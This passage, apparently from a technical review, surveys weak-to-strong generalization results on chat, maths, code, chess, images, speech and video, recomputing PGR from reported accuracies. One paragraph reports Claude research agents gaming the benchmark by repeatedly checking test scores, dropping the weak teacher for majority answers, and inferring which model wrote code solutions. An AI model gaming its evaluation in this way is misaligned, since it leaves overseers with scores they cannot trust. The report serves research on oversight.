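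2. Examples on which the probe and the teacher agree get a high weight, and examples on which they disagree get almost none. The student trains for one pass on a sample that follows these weights.
3. The procedure makes small random changes to the student's trainable weights and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent across the two orders. This step uses no labels either.
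4. Sixteen students trained from different random seeds pool their predictions, leaving out the extremes.

The teacher contributes little here. Its labels fix the sign of a direction the student already had and give training a starting point. Wen and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because they wanted any method that elicits the strong model's ability, whether or not it involves generalizing from weak labels. But a PGR of 0.93 obtained this way largely measures what the student had already learned about good replies, so it isn't comparable to the PGR of a naively trained image classifier.

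Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness of uncertain reliability. It asks the untrained student for its own opinion, using several prompts and both orders, and estimates how often the teacher errs on each sort of example. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(A is better | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × P(A is better, according to the student)

Suppose the teacher picks reply A on a kind of example where it is right 70 percent of the time, while the student gives A a probability of 0.2. The weight for A is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the new label raises A's probability to 0.37 but still favors B. The student trains on these labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats the process.

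A third method keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's own features, judged partly by whether neighbouring examples have the same label and whether a simple classifier can predict the label. It scored 0.75, apparently an excellent result, although very similar filtering had failed for EleutherAI on a different set of text tasks. The comparison isn't clean, because the agents' version discarded far more data and used extra signals, and the agents could tune it against the test score.

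Some of the 0.97 is probably an artefact of the search, because the agents could check the test score as often as they liked. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. On the maths task, where the model judges whether a solution is right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and stopped using the teacher. On the code task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which language model had written which solutions and which of those models tended to be right. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they used maths and code only to check whether methods found on chat data would transfer.

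The best method transferred, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about double the best human-tuned result. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but hurt performance on code. Wen and colleagues trace this to its heavy use of the student's untrained judgements, which are much poorer on code. They allowed settings to be retuned for the new tasks, but not changes to the methods. Seed-picking on chat data can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on maths, so the advantage over the human-tuned methods, most of which scored around 0.2 across the three tasks, must be mostly real.

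The Bayesian method did not carry over to a production model. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with data on which replies people found helpful, their best configuration gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but in the technical account it is the method that scored 0.78, so nobody has reported a production test of the 0.97 method. The trial failed because Sonnet 4's base model, when forced to answer A or B with a single token, had preferences too weak to correct the labels. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger ones. This is one failure of one method, but it fits the pattern on code, which is that these methods need a student whose own predictions are already usable.

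Optimising on several benchmarks at once may be one remedy for such over-specialised methods. In a later project that involved no weak teacher, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. Methods optimised on three to five benchmarks at once also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, whereas optimising on a single benchmark produced no methods that generalized. The earlier PGR of 0.97 came from a search on a single task.

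### Learning which weak labels to believe

The agents' methods decide how far to trust a label by consulting the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the teacher instead, because a model's internal features can indicate that an answer is wrong even when the model states it confidently. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher answers questions from a dataset with known answers. For each one, the researchers save the teacher's last-layer features at the final token of its answer and record whether the answer was right.
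2. A small neural network, the trust function, learns to predict from those features whether the answer is right.
3. The teacher labels new questions that have no known answers, and the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels only.

For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on one multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and scored answers to five other question sets. For maths, it was trained on the MATH dataset and scored solutions to harder competition problems. For chess, it was trained on some puzzles and used on others from the same collection.

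Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a measure called Recovery, which resembles PGR but uses the untrained student as its baseline instead of the teacher. The two measures differ greatly when the student is already better than its teacher. The table gives accuracies for some of their student-teacher pairs and the PGR calculated from those accuracies.

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Naive | Trust-filtered | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, filtered |
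|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 83% | 99% |
| Knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Maths | Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 82% | 95% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% | 50% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% | 113% |

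In the first row, naive training has a PGR of 83 percent, but the untrained student would already have a PGR of 81 percent. Recovery is the better measure here of what the weak labels added. By that measure, naive training achieved 12 percent of the improvement that correct labels achieve, and trust filtering achieved 96 percent. A high PGR for a capable student may reflect almost no learning.

Filtering brought students close to the ceiling on knowledge and maths. In five of the eight knowledge pairs, the student's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training on correct labels, and in one they were better. In maths, Recovery was about 90 percent even though only 69 percent of the selected labels were correct. Chess results depended heavily on the models. Qwen students often beat the ceiling, while the larger OLMo students remained well short of it.

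Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested several explanations for how a student trained on chess puzzles can beat the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, so they built a random training set with the same mix of difficulty. That recovered most of the benefit for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, but a 14-billion-parameter student scored 35.9 percent, below even naive training. They also checked whether the teacher's supposed mistakes were good moves. About 5 percent of the selected labels disagreed with the official answer, and a chess engine often rated the teacher's move higher. Replacing those labels with the official ones lowered the largest student's score only from 44.1 to 43.6 percent, still well above the ceiling model's 39.9 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from which puzzles the student saw.

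Filtering also helped when each trained student became the next teacher. A chain that ended with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.2 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for learning directly from the smallest teacher and 39.1 percent for a chain without filtering. Burns and colleagues had also found that training through a chain of gradually larger models improved results on chess.

The method's main drawback is needing correct labels to train the trust function. These can come from an easier dataset, which makes the maths result the most relevant one for supervising models on problems that people can't solve. But the trust function works less well on a different kind of question from the one it was trained on, for example when it moves from multiple choice to chess. In the chess experiments, the labelled puzzles came from the same collection as the test puzzles, and the main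 comparisons leave out the obvious alternative of training the student directly on those labelled puzzles.

### Copying the change and leaving the model behind

For reasoning tasks, three methods from 2026 transfer the benefit of reinforcement learning from a small model to a larger one, whereas the methods described so far give the student answers to learn from. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions, a program called a verifier checks the answers, and training reinforces the solutions that pass. Running it on a large model takes a lot of compute, so the three methods run it on the small one.

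The simplest way to transfer what the small model learned is on-policy distillation. The student writes its own solutions, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards those of the small model. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, show that this can make the student worse. Before distillation, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7 percent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The small teacher scored 51.3 percent after reinforcement learning, and distillation lowered the student's score to about 50 percent.

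The alternative is to compare the small model with itself, before and after reinforcement learning:

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the small model gives to answer y to question x. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the probability of one next word from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowered that of the most likely word from 0.80 to 0.70. The log-ratios are +0.69 and −0.13. A student that imitates the small model will learn to favour the most likely word, but one that follows the log-ratio will move towards the word whose probability rose.

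Treating the log-ratio Δ as a reward has a mathematical justification. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually maximises a reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The optimum is π_after ∝ π_before · exp(r/β), and taking logarithms gives Δ = r/β − log Z(x). Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given question, Δ ranks those answers exactly as r does. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the ranking is approximate too.

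Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, uses the log-ratio as a reward for each of the student's candidate tokens, with a penalty that keeps the student near its starting point. The same 7-billion-parameter student rose from 56.7 to 63.1 percent on AIME 2024. Their headline result is a larger gain, from 48.3 to 58.3 percent, but that student initially scored below its teacher. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs and needed no verifier, although training the small model had required one.

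Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use the difference to build an imaginary teacher. Their method, W2S-OPD, takes the raw scores (logits) that the models assign to each possible next token, and adds the small model's change to the scores of the student's original version:

teacher = softmax(z_student + α · (z_after − z_before))

The student then learns from this teacher by ordinary distillation. With a 4-billion-parameter model as the source, an 8-billion-parameter student went from 17.0 to 51.8 percent on average over four maths benchmarks. The small model itself scored 48.8, and a student that imitated it directly scored 46.5. On code the student stayed slightly below the small model. W2S-OPD needs no verifier for the student, and one version needs none at all. It uses the difference between two untrained models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters,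 and it still raised the maths average from 17.0 to 23.0 percent, although both models were weaker than the student. (A further version gives one small model correct and wrong hints, which requires reference solutions.)

OPRD, from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, does need a verifier for the student. The student goes through reinforcement learning of its own, and the small model's change only adjusts the size of its steps. If g is the update that the verifier's reward calls for at some token, and d is the direction of the small model's change scaled to length 1, the student uses

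g′ = g + λ (d · g) d

The method enlarges the part of the update g that lies along d, the direction of the small model's change, whether that part points with d or against it. The rest of the update stays the same. When the verifier gives no signal, g is zero, and so is the modified update g′. The small model can therefore speed up learning but can't provide a training target. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.9 percent on four maths benchmarks over the course of training, compared with 38.7 percent for its teacher and 39.4 percent for reinforcement learning alone.

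PGR is not very useful for such results. The natural ceiling is the same student after ordinary reinforcement learning, but that student scores only 0.7 points above the teacher on this measure, so OPRD would have a PGR of about 1,800 percent.

Park and colleagues also compared the three methods on one maths and two logic tasks. OPRD averaged 60.8 percent, W2S-OPD 49.2 and Direct-OPD 37.8, compared with 45.4 for plain reinforcement learning. Yet Feng and colleagues had found that Direct-OPD beats reinforcement learning on the larger model for the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers and acknowledge that W2S-OPD and Direct-OPD are sensitive to them, so Direct-OPD's low score may reflect the tuning more than the method. OPRD is also sensitive to which version of the small model it measures the change from. On a puzzle called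 Color Cube, the small model had learned early on to give much shorter answers, and the student did the same and stalled at 52.5 percent. Measuring the change from a slightly later version of the small model, after its answers had shortened, raised the student's score to 89.5.

In one experiment beyond text, Park and colleagues applied OPRD to vision-language models that use tools to answer questions about images. It improved on plain reinforcement learning by 3.2 points, compared with text gains of 12.5 points for maths, 13.4 for logic puzzles and 4.4 for code. The visual gain is the smallest, but it is only 1.2 points below the gain for code, which is itself 8.1 points below the gain for maths.

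### How much comes from method and task

These comparisons hold the modality at text and change one other thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Method | chat preferences, Qwen 0.5B to 4B | 23% (best human-tuned) to 97% |
| Method | reviews by new reviewers, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | −43% to 86% |
| Task | the agents' best method, Qwen 0.5B to 4B | 47% (code) to 97% (chat) |
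| Task | the agents' second method, Qwen 0.5B to 4B | below 0 (code) to 75% (maths) |
| Models | chess with trust filtering | 50% (OLMo2) to 113% (Qwen3) |

The review figures come from Jeon and colleagues, who tried eight methods on the same data. A Bayesian way of combining three teachers did worst and RAVEN did best. The 129-percentage-point range in PGR corresponds to less than 6 points of accuracy, because the ceiling was only 4.4 points above the teacher. The chat result is more impressive because Wen and colleagues chose models with a substantial gap, but the agents could check the test score repeatedly, which helped. The maths result of 94 percent better indicates what changing the method can do.

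Results on preference tasks also depend on the choice of models. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

A better method can add roughly 70 points of PGR on the same task with the same models, and changing the task can move PGR by 50 points or more when the method and models stay the same. These effects can't be added up or separated into shares because they interact: the agents' second method was a large improvement on maths and harmful on code. Restricting the comparison to naive fine-tuning removes the differences in method but not those between tasks. Burns and colleagues' results with naive fine-tuning ranged from near zero on some chess pairs to more than half the gap on the language benchmarks. A PGR 30 or 40 points lower on images, speech or robot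 control would therefore be within the range already seen among text tasks.

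## Images, speech and video

Among perceptual data, images have the most weak-to-strong experiments, and the results vary about as much as they do on text. With the same student model and image set, PGR ranges from −72 to 90 percent depending on the teacher and the training method. Speech and video have far fewer results, mostly from engineers who wanted a better speech recogniser or quality meter and had no reason to compute PGR.

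### Image classifiers with smaller teachers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, brought the question to image classification soon after Burns and colleagues had raised it for language. Their main proposal is a new version of the confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own current answer. In the original, a single number α sets how much that answer counts. Guo and colleagues set the weight separately for each image:

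L = (1 − β(x)) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + β(x) · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

As before, f(x) is the student's prediction, f_w(x) the teacher's, and f̂(x) the student's single most likely answer. The published formula for β contains exponentials of two cross-entropies, but it simplifies. If p_own is the probability that the student gives to its own top answer, and p_teacher the probability that it gives to the teacher's top answer, then

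β(x) = p_teacher / (p_own + p_teacher)

When student and teacher agree, β is one half. If the student instead gives "fox" a probability of 0.80 and the teacher's answer, "dog", 0.10, then β is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, and the teacher's label gets a weight of 0.89. This reverses the stated aim of letting a confident student rely on itself. Putting p_own in the numerator would give β the intended value of 0.89, so the printed formula may have its terms swapped, and the experiments may have used the right version. Using β instead of a fixed α raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points in each of the seven pairings where the student saw only the teacher's labels.

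The table lists those seven pairings, with PGR calculated from the accuracies. CIFAR-100 contains tiny pictures in 100 classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of thousands of species. "Plain" means the student is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities.

| Images | Teacher and student | Teacher | Plain | Adaptive loss | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
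| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 to ResNet32×4 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 | 74% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 to WRN-40-2 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 84% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V2 to ResNet32×4 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 70% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 to VGG13 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 63% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 to ResNet50 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 48% | 58% |
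| ImageNet | ResNet50 to ViT-B | 80.4 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 62% | 68% |
| iNaturalist | weaker network to ViT-B | 67.4 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 53% | 58% |

Plain imitation recovers between 48 and 84 percent of the gap, somewhat more than the 42 to 74 percent that DINO students recovered from AlexNet's labels. But this probably overstates how much these students recovered. Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's training pictures separate from the ones it labelled. Guo and colleagues do not describe doing this, and they follow the set-ups of ordinary distillation, in which a teacher labels the same pictures it trained on. A network that gets 72 percent of new pictures right usually does much better on pictures it trained on, so the teacher's labels were probably more accurate than its test score suggests. Some of the apparent recovery may just be correct labels passed on by the teacher.

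Guo and colleagues also claim that their students surpass the same models fine-tuned on the whole dataset, but this is true only of students that received the correct labels along with the teacher's. With both, ViT-B reached 83.86 percent on ImageNet, compared with 83.53 from correct labels alone, and 76.03 percent on iNaturalist, compared with 75.28. With the teacher's labels alone, it scored 1.0 and 3.3 points lower than with correct labels alone, and all five CIFAR-100 students also fell short. A weak teacher can therefore add a little to correct labels, perhaps because its probabilities show which classes look alike. But when MobileNet-V2 taught ResNet50 alongside the correct labels, plain imitation lowered the student's accuracy from 80.4 to 78.6 percent, while the adaptive loss raised it to 81.0.

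The students in Guo and colleagues' experiments had not been trained on the task's correct labels before they learned from the weak teacher. The CIFAR-100 students started from random weights. The ViT-B had learned by masked autoencoding, in which a network sees part of a picture and fills in the rest, so it had seen the ImageNet pictures but not their labels. This matters because Guo and colleagues propose networks pretrained on ImageNet as the visual counterpart of large language models, and a network pretrained with ImageNet's labels would hardly need a teacher to classify ImageNet.

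The CIFAR-100 results have a different problem, which is that students that start from random weights have no knowledge for weak labels to draw out. They beat their teachers because a better network can learn more from the same pictures. That effect is real, but it is not the one Burns and colleagues were studying. In some of the few-shot experiments, where a model learns new classes from a handful of examples, the teacher was no weaker than the student. Two of the four teachers in one set scored 65.3 and 66.5 percent, while the student trained without them scored 65.1 percent.

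### Students pretrained on images and text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. It can therefore classify pictures without further training by comparing each one with the names of the classes. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP as the student and smaller image classifiers as teachers. The teachers learned from one set of labelled pictures and then labelled a separate set for CLIP to learn from. The pictures came from DomainNet, a dataset of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

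Li and colleagues compared three ways of training the student:

1. A linear probe is a new classifier on top of the image features. It does not use the text encoder.
2. Prompt tuning keeps the text encoder. Each class name goes through it behind a few artificial words, and training adjusts only those words.
3. Class prototypes are their own method. Every class has a vector that starts as CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Training then shifts the vectors until their similarity to the pictures reproduces the teacher's probabilities.

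| Style | Teacher | Probe | Prompt | Prototypes | Ceiling | PGR, probe | PGR, prompt | PGR, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.2 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 50% | 34% | 84% |
| Infographics | 31.7 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 21% | 23% | 75% |
| Paintings | 67.9 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Quick drawings | 46.7 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 45% | 20% | 39% |
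| Sketches | 52.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 53% | 53% | 82% |
| Photographs | 85.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 | – | – | – |

(Li and colleagues do not report PGR, so these figures follow from their accuracies. On photographs the ceiling is only 0.24 points above the teacher, and the formula would give the probe a PGR of −600 percent.)

Probing and prompt tuning come within about a point of each other in accuracy on every style. The form of the label matters more than the choice between them. In the table, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. When the probe learned from single answers instead, its average accuracy fell from 61.1 to 57.7 percent, and it did worse than its teacher on five of the six styles. On clipart, with the same teacher, student and pictures, PGR fell from 50 to −3 percent for the probe and from 34 to −72 percent for prompt tuning.

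The original confidence loss badly hurt performance on two of the styles. A probe trained with it scored 18.4 percent on infographics, 13 points below its teacher, and 30.6 percent on quick drawings, 16 points below. The loss reinforces the probe's own predictions, and few of a new probe's predictions are worth reinforcing. On OfficeHome, another collection of pictures in four styles, the same loss worked slightly better than plain imitation of the teacher's probabilities.

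The choice of teacher also has a large effect on PGR. Li and colleagues repeated the clipart experiment with five teachers, including a convolutional vision transformer (CvT-13). The ceiling was 74.3 percent throughout, and PGR is in brackets:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Probe, single answers | Probe, probabilities | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.3 | 62.2 (47%) | 65.9 (63%) | 71.9 (90%) |
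| ResNet-18 | 55.2 | 64.3 (48%) | 66.8 (61%) | 72.3 (89%) |
| ResNet-26 | 57.2 | 64.2 (41%) | 67.3 (59%) | 71.8 (86%) |
| ResNet-34 | 60.0 | 64.7 (33%) | 68.5 (60%) | 72.1 (85%) |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 69.5 | 69.5 (1%) | 71.5 (43%) | 72.5 (63%) |

With single answers, PGR fell from 48 to 1 percent as the teacher improved, although the student's accuracy rose. On OfficeHome, where the ceiling was 15 to 24 points above the teacher, the same simple method recovered 30 to 65 percent of the gap. The two experiments give very different impressions of how well weak supervision works on images.

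The prototype column is unusual because the teachers differ by 18 points, yet the students all finish within 0.7 points of each other. Most of the students' ability therefore probably comes from something other than the teacher, and CLIP's own knowledge of the class names is the obvious candidate. CLIP's accuracy before training would settle this, but the comparison tables leave it out. Without it, readers can't tell whether a high PGR reflects very little learning, as it did for one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' language students.

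Results on quick drawings give this reading some support. Li and colleagues note that untrained CLIP recognises these drawings poorly, and the prototype method gained only 1.3 points over the teacher on them, finishing slightly behind the linear probe. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because prompt tuning also starts from the class names and did no better than a probe that ignores them. Li and colleagues think that probes and tuned prompts overfit to the teacher. The prototypes may do better because training moves them less from their starting point.

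CLIP also differs from the DINO students in that it was trained on captions, while they were trained on images alone. Captions often name the object in the picture, so CLIP's pretraining data, like a language model's, already contains something close to labels. Its high PGRs may therefore have more in common with the text results than with those of a purely visual model.

### When recognisers label speech for other recognisers

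Speech researchers have begun to use the term "weak-to-strong", as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Speech Recognition*, which Khorram and colleagues at Google presented at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2025. The practice of training one recogniser on another's transcripts, called pseudo-labelling, is much older, and the teacher has usually been the stronger model. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one line of work in which a strong teacher transcribes unlabelled recordings for a student, and another in which a model repeatedly retrains on its own transcripts. *Learning When to Trust Which Teacher for Weakly Supervised ASR* (Agrawal, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a third arrangement, in which several recognisers, each an expert in one domain or accent, transcribe for a single student, and a selector picks the expert to trust for each recording.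 This improved results by 4 to 25 percent over simpler schemes such as using one expert or weighting them all equally.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100 percent if a model adds many words. PGR works the same way with error rates, because both differences in its formula change sign.

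One recent study contains everything needed to calculate it. Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, had three recognisers transcribe 1,410 hours of conversations about banking, insurance, retail and telecoms. They merged the three transcripts in different ways:

- by a procedure that settles disagreements mostly by majority
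- with a small language model that reads all three versions and writes a corrected one
- with a model that also listens to the recording

A new recogniser then trained on the result. For comparison, another copy trained on human transcripts of the same recordings.

| Source of the labels | Error of the labelling system | Error of the student | Error with human transcripts | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
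| Majority procedure | 14.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 75% |
| Language model | 11.8 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 94% |
| Model that also listens | 10.5 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 121% |

(Each error rate is the average over the four subjects, and PGR follows from the averages.)

These figures are high, but the student is too small for a standard weak-to-strong test. It has 65 million parameters, while two of the three recognisers that labelled its data have more than a billion. It outperforms them because it specialises in this kind of conversation. The two correcting models had also trained on 289 hours of similar conversations with correct transcripts, so their labels were less weak than those from the majority procedure. The student passes the ceiling in the last row, perhaps because the machine transcripts were more consistent than the human ones, as Prakash and colleagues suggest, but the margin is only a quarter of a point.

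The same method produces no valid PGR on audiobooks, because the teacher beats the ceiling. On the cleaner test set, the majority procedure used as the teacher had an error rate of 2.2 percent, while the student and the ceiling model, which was trained on human transcripts, both had 3.4 percent. The teacher did better partly because one of the three recognisers had trained on those same audiobooks.

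Arabic speech provides a clearer case of students that outperform the model that labelled their data. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) built a labelling model for each of five dialects from a few dozen hours of manual transcripts, after pretraining on unlabelled speech. Each model transcribed a much larger collection of recordings, and new recognisers trained on those transcripts had lower error rates than the labelling models on all five dialects. The relative reductions were 12.6 percent for Algerian Arabic, 7.8 for Egyptian, 6.6 for Saudi, 5.7 for Syrian and 4.3 for Iraqi, or roughly one to five points in absolute terms. The Saudi and Syrian recognisers went through four rounds in which the latest model relabelled the data. There is no ceiling to compare the students with, because the project lacked accurate transcripts for thousands of hours of dialect speech.

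In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, so neither was stronger. They used models from Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, on English spoken with ten African accents. For Whisper Small, training on machine transcripts cut the average error rate from 54.9 to 47.2 percent, more than half the reduction from training on correct transcripts, which cut it to 41.0. But a model trained only on correct transcripts of other accents already had an error rate of 48.6 percent. It and the student differ by less than half a point on nine of the ten accents, and the tenth, Hausa, accounts for the whole difference in the averages. Lin and colleagues describe the teacher as a model trained on the other accents. If it was this one, the student learned to reproduce it and almost nothing more.

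The student copied specific mistakes as well. The teacher heard "survived" as "as a vif", and a student trained on its transcripts later wrote "is a vice" for "survives". Discarding transcripts in which the teacher had low confidence did not help, and for Whisper Small it slightly raised the average error. The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose resembles the text methods that copy the change in a model and leave the model behind. They take accents for which correct transcripts exist and train two copies of the recogniser, one on correct transcripts and one on the machine's. The difference between the two sets of weights serves as a correction:

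θ_corrected = θ_student + λ · (θ_correct − θ_machine)

They choose λ with data from the accents that have correct transcripts. The correction lowered the average error from 47.2 to 45.0 percent for Whisper Small and from 89.3 to 57.7 percent for the much less capable Whisper Tiny. It also helped when Tiny taught Small, the one arrangement here in which a weaker recogniser teaches a stronger one from the same family. But it raised Whisper Small's error on Hausa from 58.2 to 78.0 percent. The method assumes that the recogniser makes the same kinds of mistake on every accent, which evidently isn't always true.

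### Five thousand hours of careless transcripts

*From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (Attia, Demszky and colleagues, 2025) used weak labels made by people. The data were more than 5,000 hours of recordings from primary-school maths lessons, most of them transcribed for research on teaching rather than to train a speech recogniser. The transcribers skipped some words, replaced others, removed all names for privacy, and gave times that were often wrong by tens of seconds. Attia and colleagues also had accurate transcripts of 13 hours, of which they used 10 for training. Their recogniser was a version of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled audio, and had already been adapted to classroom sound.

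| Training data | Error rate, same collection | Error rate, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| 5,000 hours of weak transcripts | 36.2 | 50.8 |
| 10 hours of accurate transcripts | 21.1 | 31.5 |
| 10 accurate hours plus 40 hours transcribed by a model | 17.5 | 27.4 |
| Weak transcripts, then 10 hours of TED talks | 25.6 | 42.6 |
| Weak transcripts, then 10 accurate hours | 16.5 | 25.1 |

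Ten hours of accurately labeled speech helped far more than 5,000 hours of carelessly labeled speech, but training on the 5,000 hours first still cut the final error rate from 21.1 to 16.5 percent. Adding a language model that corrects unlikely word sequences lowered it further, to 13.5 percent.

These numbers aren't enough to calculate a PGR, because the transcribers have no score on the test recordings and measuring the ceiling would require 5,000 hours of accurate transcripts, which nobody has. Attia and colleagues suggest that their best model may come close to that ceiling, but this can't be checked. That model also trained on correct labels at the end, which a student in a weak-to-strong experiment never does. The study therefore measures how much weak supervision helps when it is followed by training on a small amount of good data.

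The speech recogniser trained only on weak transcripts of classroom recordings learned to leave things out, as the transcribers had. In one recording, it transcribed the first few sentences, skipped several instructions to the class, and resumed later. Ten hours of accurately transcribed TED talks lowered its error rate by more than 10 points, even though the talks bear little resemblance to a classroom. This suggests that the recogniser had learned a good deal about classroom speech from the weak transcripts, while also learning to skip parts of it.

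Attia and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they deliberately damaged correct transcripts of TED talks. In one version, each word had a 5 percent chance of being deleted, a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a similar-sounding word or a common misspelling, and a 5 percent chance of being repeated, and half of the sentences began or ended in the wrong place. About three words in ten were therefore wrong, but a recogniser trained entirely on these transcripts had an error rate of 9.7 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for one trained on correct transcripts. If we treat the damaged transcripts as a teacher with an error rate of 30 percent, PGR is about 90 percent. When they damaged every word, the recogniser's error rate was 80.4 percent.

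We can learn very little about weak teachers from the 90 percent result, because the errors were random and a student can average those out. A student can't average out the same wrong word repeated many times, which is why Lin and colleagues' student wrote "is a vice". The concentration of errors also seems to matter. Damaging every word in a quarter of the sentences led to an error rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 9.7 percent when a similar number of errors were scattered over all the sentences.

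### Judging the quality of videos

*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies weak-to-strong training to predicting how good a video looks to human viewers. The teachers were five existing quality models, all trained on the same set of human ratings. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on text, images and video, with an added component for motion. In the first experiment, each teacher scored 27,000 videos from social media, and a separate student learned from each set of scores.

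The measure is a rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if a model ranks the videos in the same order as the viewers and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. "Familiar" test sets contain ordinary user-made videos like the ones the teachers trained on. The unfamiliar ones include videos of computer games and videos with high frame rates or very high resolutions.

| Teacher | Familiar: teacher | Familiar: student | Unfamiliar: teacher | Unfamiliar: student |
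|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinimalisticVQA (VII) | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.490 | 0.515 |
| MinimalisticVQA (IX) | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| FAST-VQA | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.486 | 0.543 |
| DOVER | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.519 | 0.549 |
| Q-Align | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.578 |
| Human ratings | – | 0.851 | – | 0.577 |

On familiar videos, the students did no better than their teachers, but they had little room to improve, since even the student trained on human ratings was at most 0.034 ahead of any teacher. On unfamiliar videos, every student beat its teacher, by between 0.008 and 0.057. With the student trained on human ratings as the ceiling, PGR on these videos is 29 percent for the first teacher, 63 percent for FAST-VQA and 52 percent for DOVER. For the other two teachers, the ceiling is so close to the teacher's score that PGR exceeds 100 percent. These figures are rough because the human ratings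 belong to a different set of videos. A true ceiling would need human ratings of the social-media videos.

This result need not contradict the photograph experiments of Jeon and colleagues, where unfamiliar data reduced or eliminated the student's gain, because the two designs differ. Their teacher had to label corrupted photographs that it could barely recognise. Cao and colleagues' teachers labelled a broad mix of ordinary videos, and the unfamiliar material appeared only in the test. Part of the student's gain may also come from that broader mix, which included kinds of video that the teachers never trained on. But the student's stronger pretraining clearly matters too, because the student that learned from human ratings used the same training set as the teachers and still did better than all five of them on unfamiliar videos.

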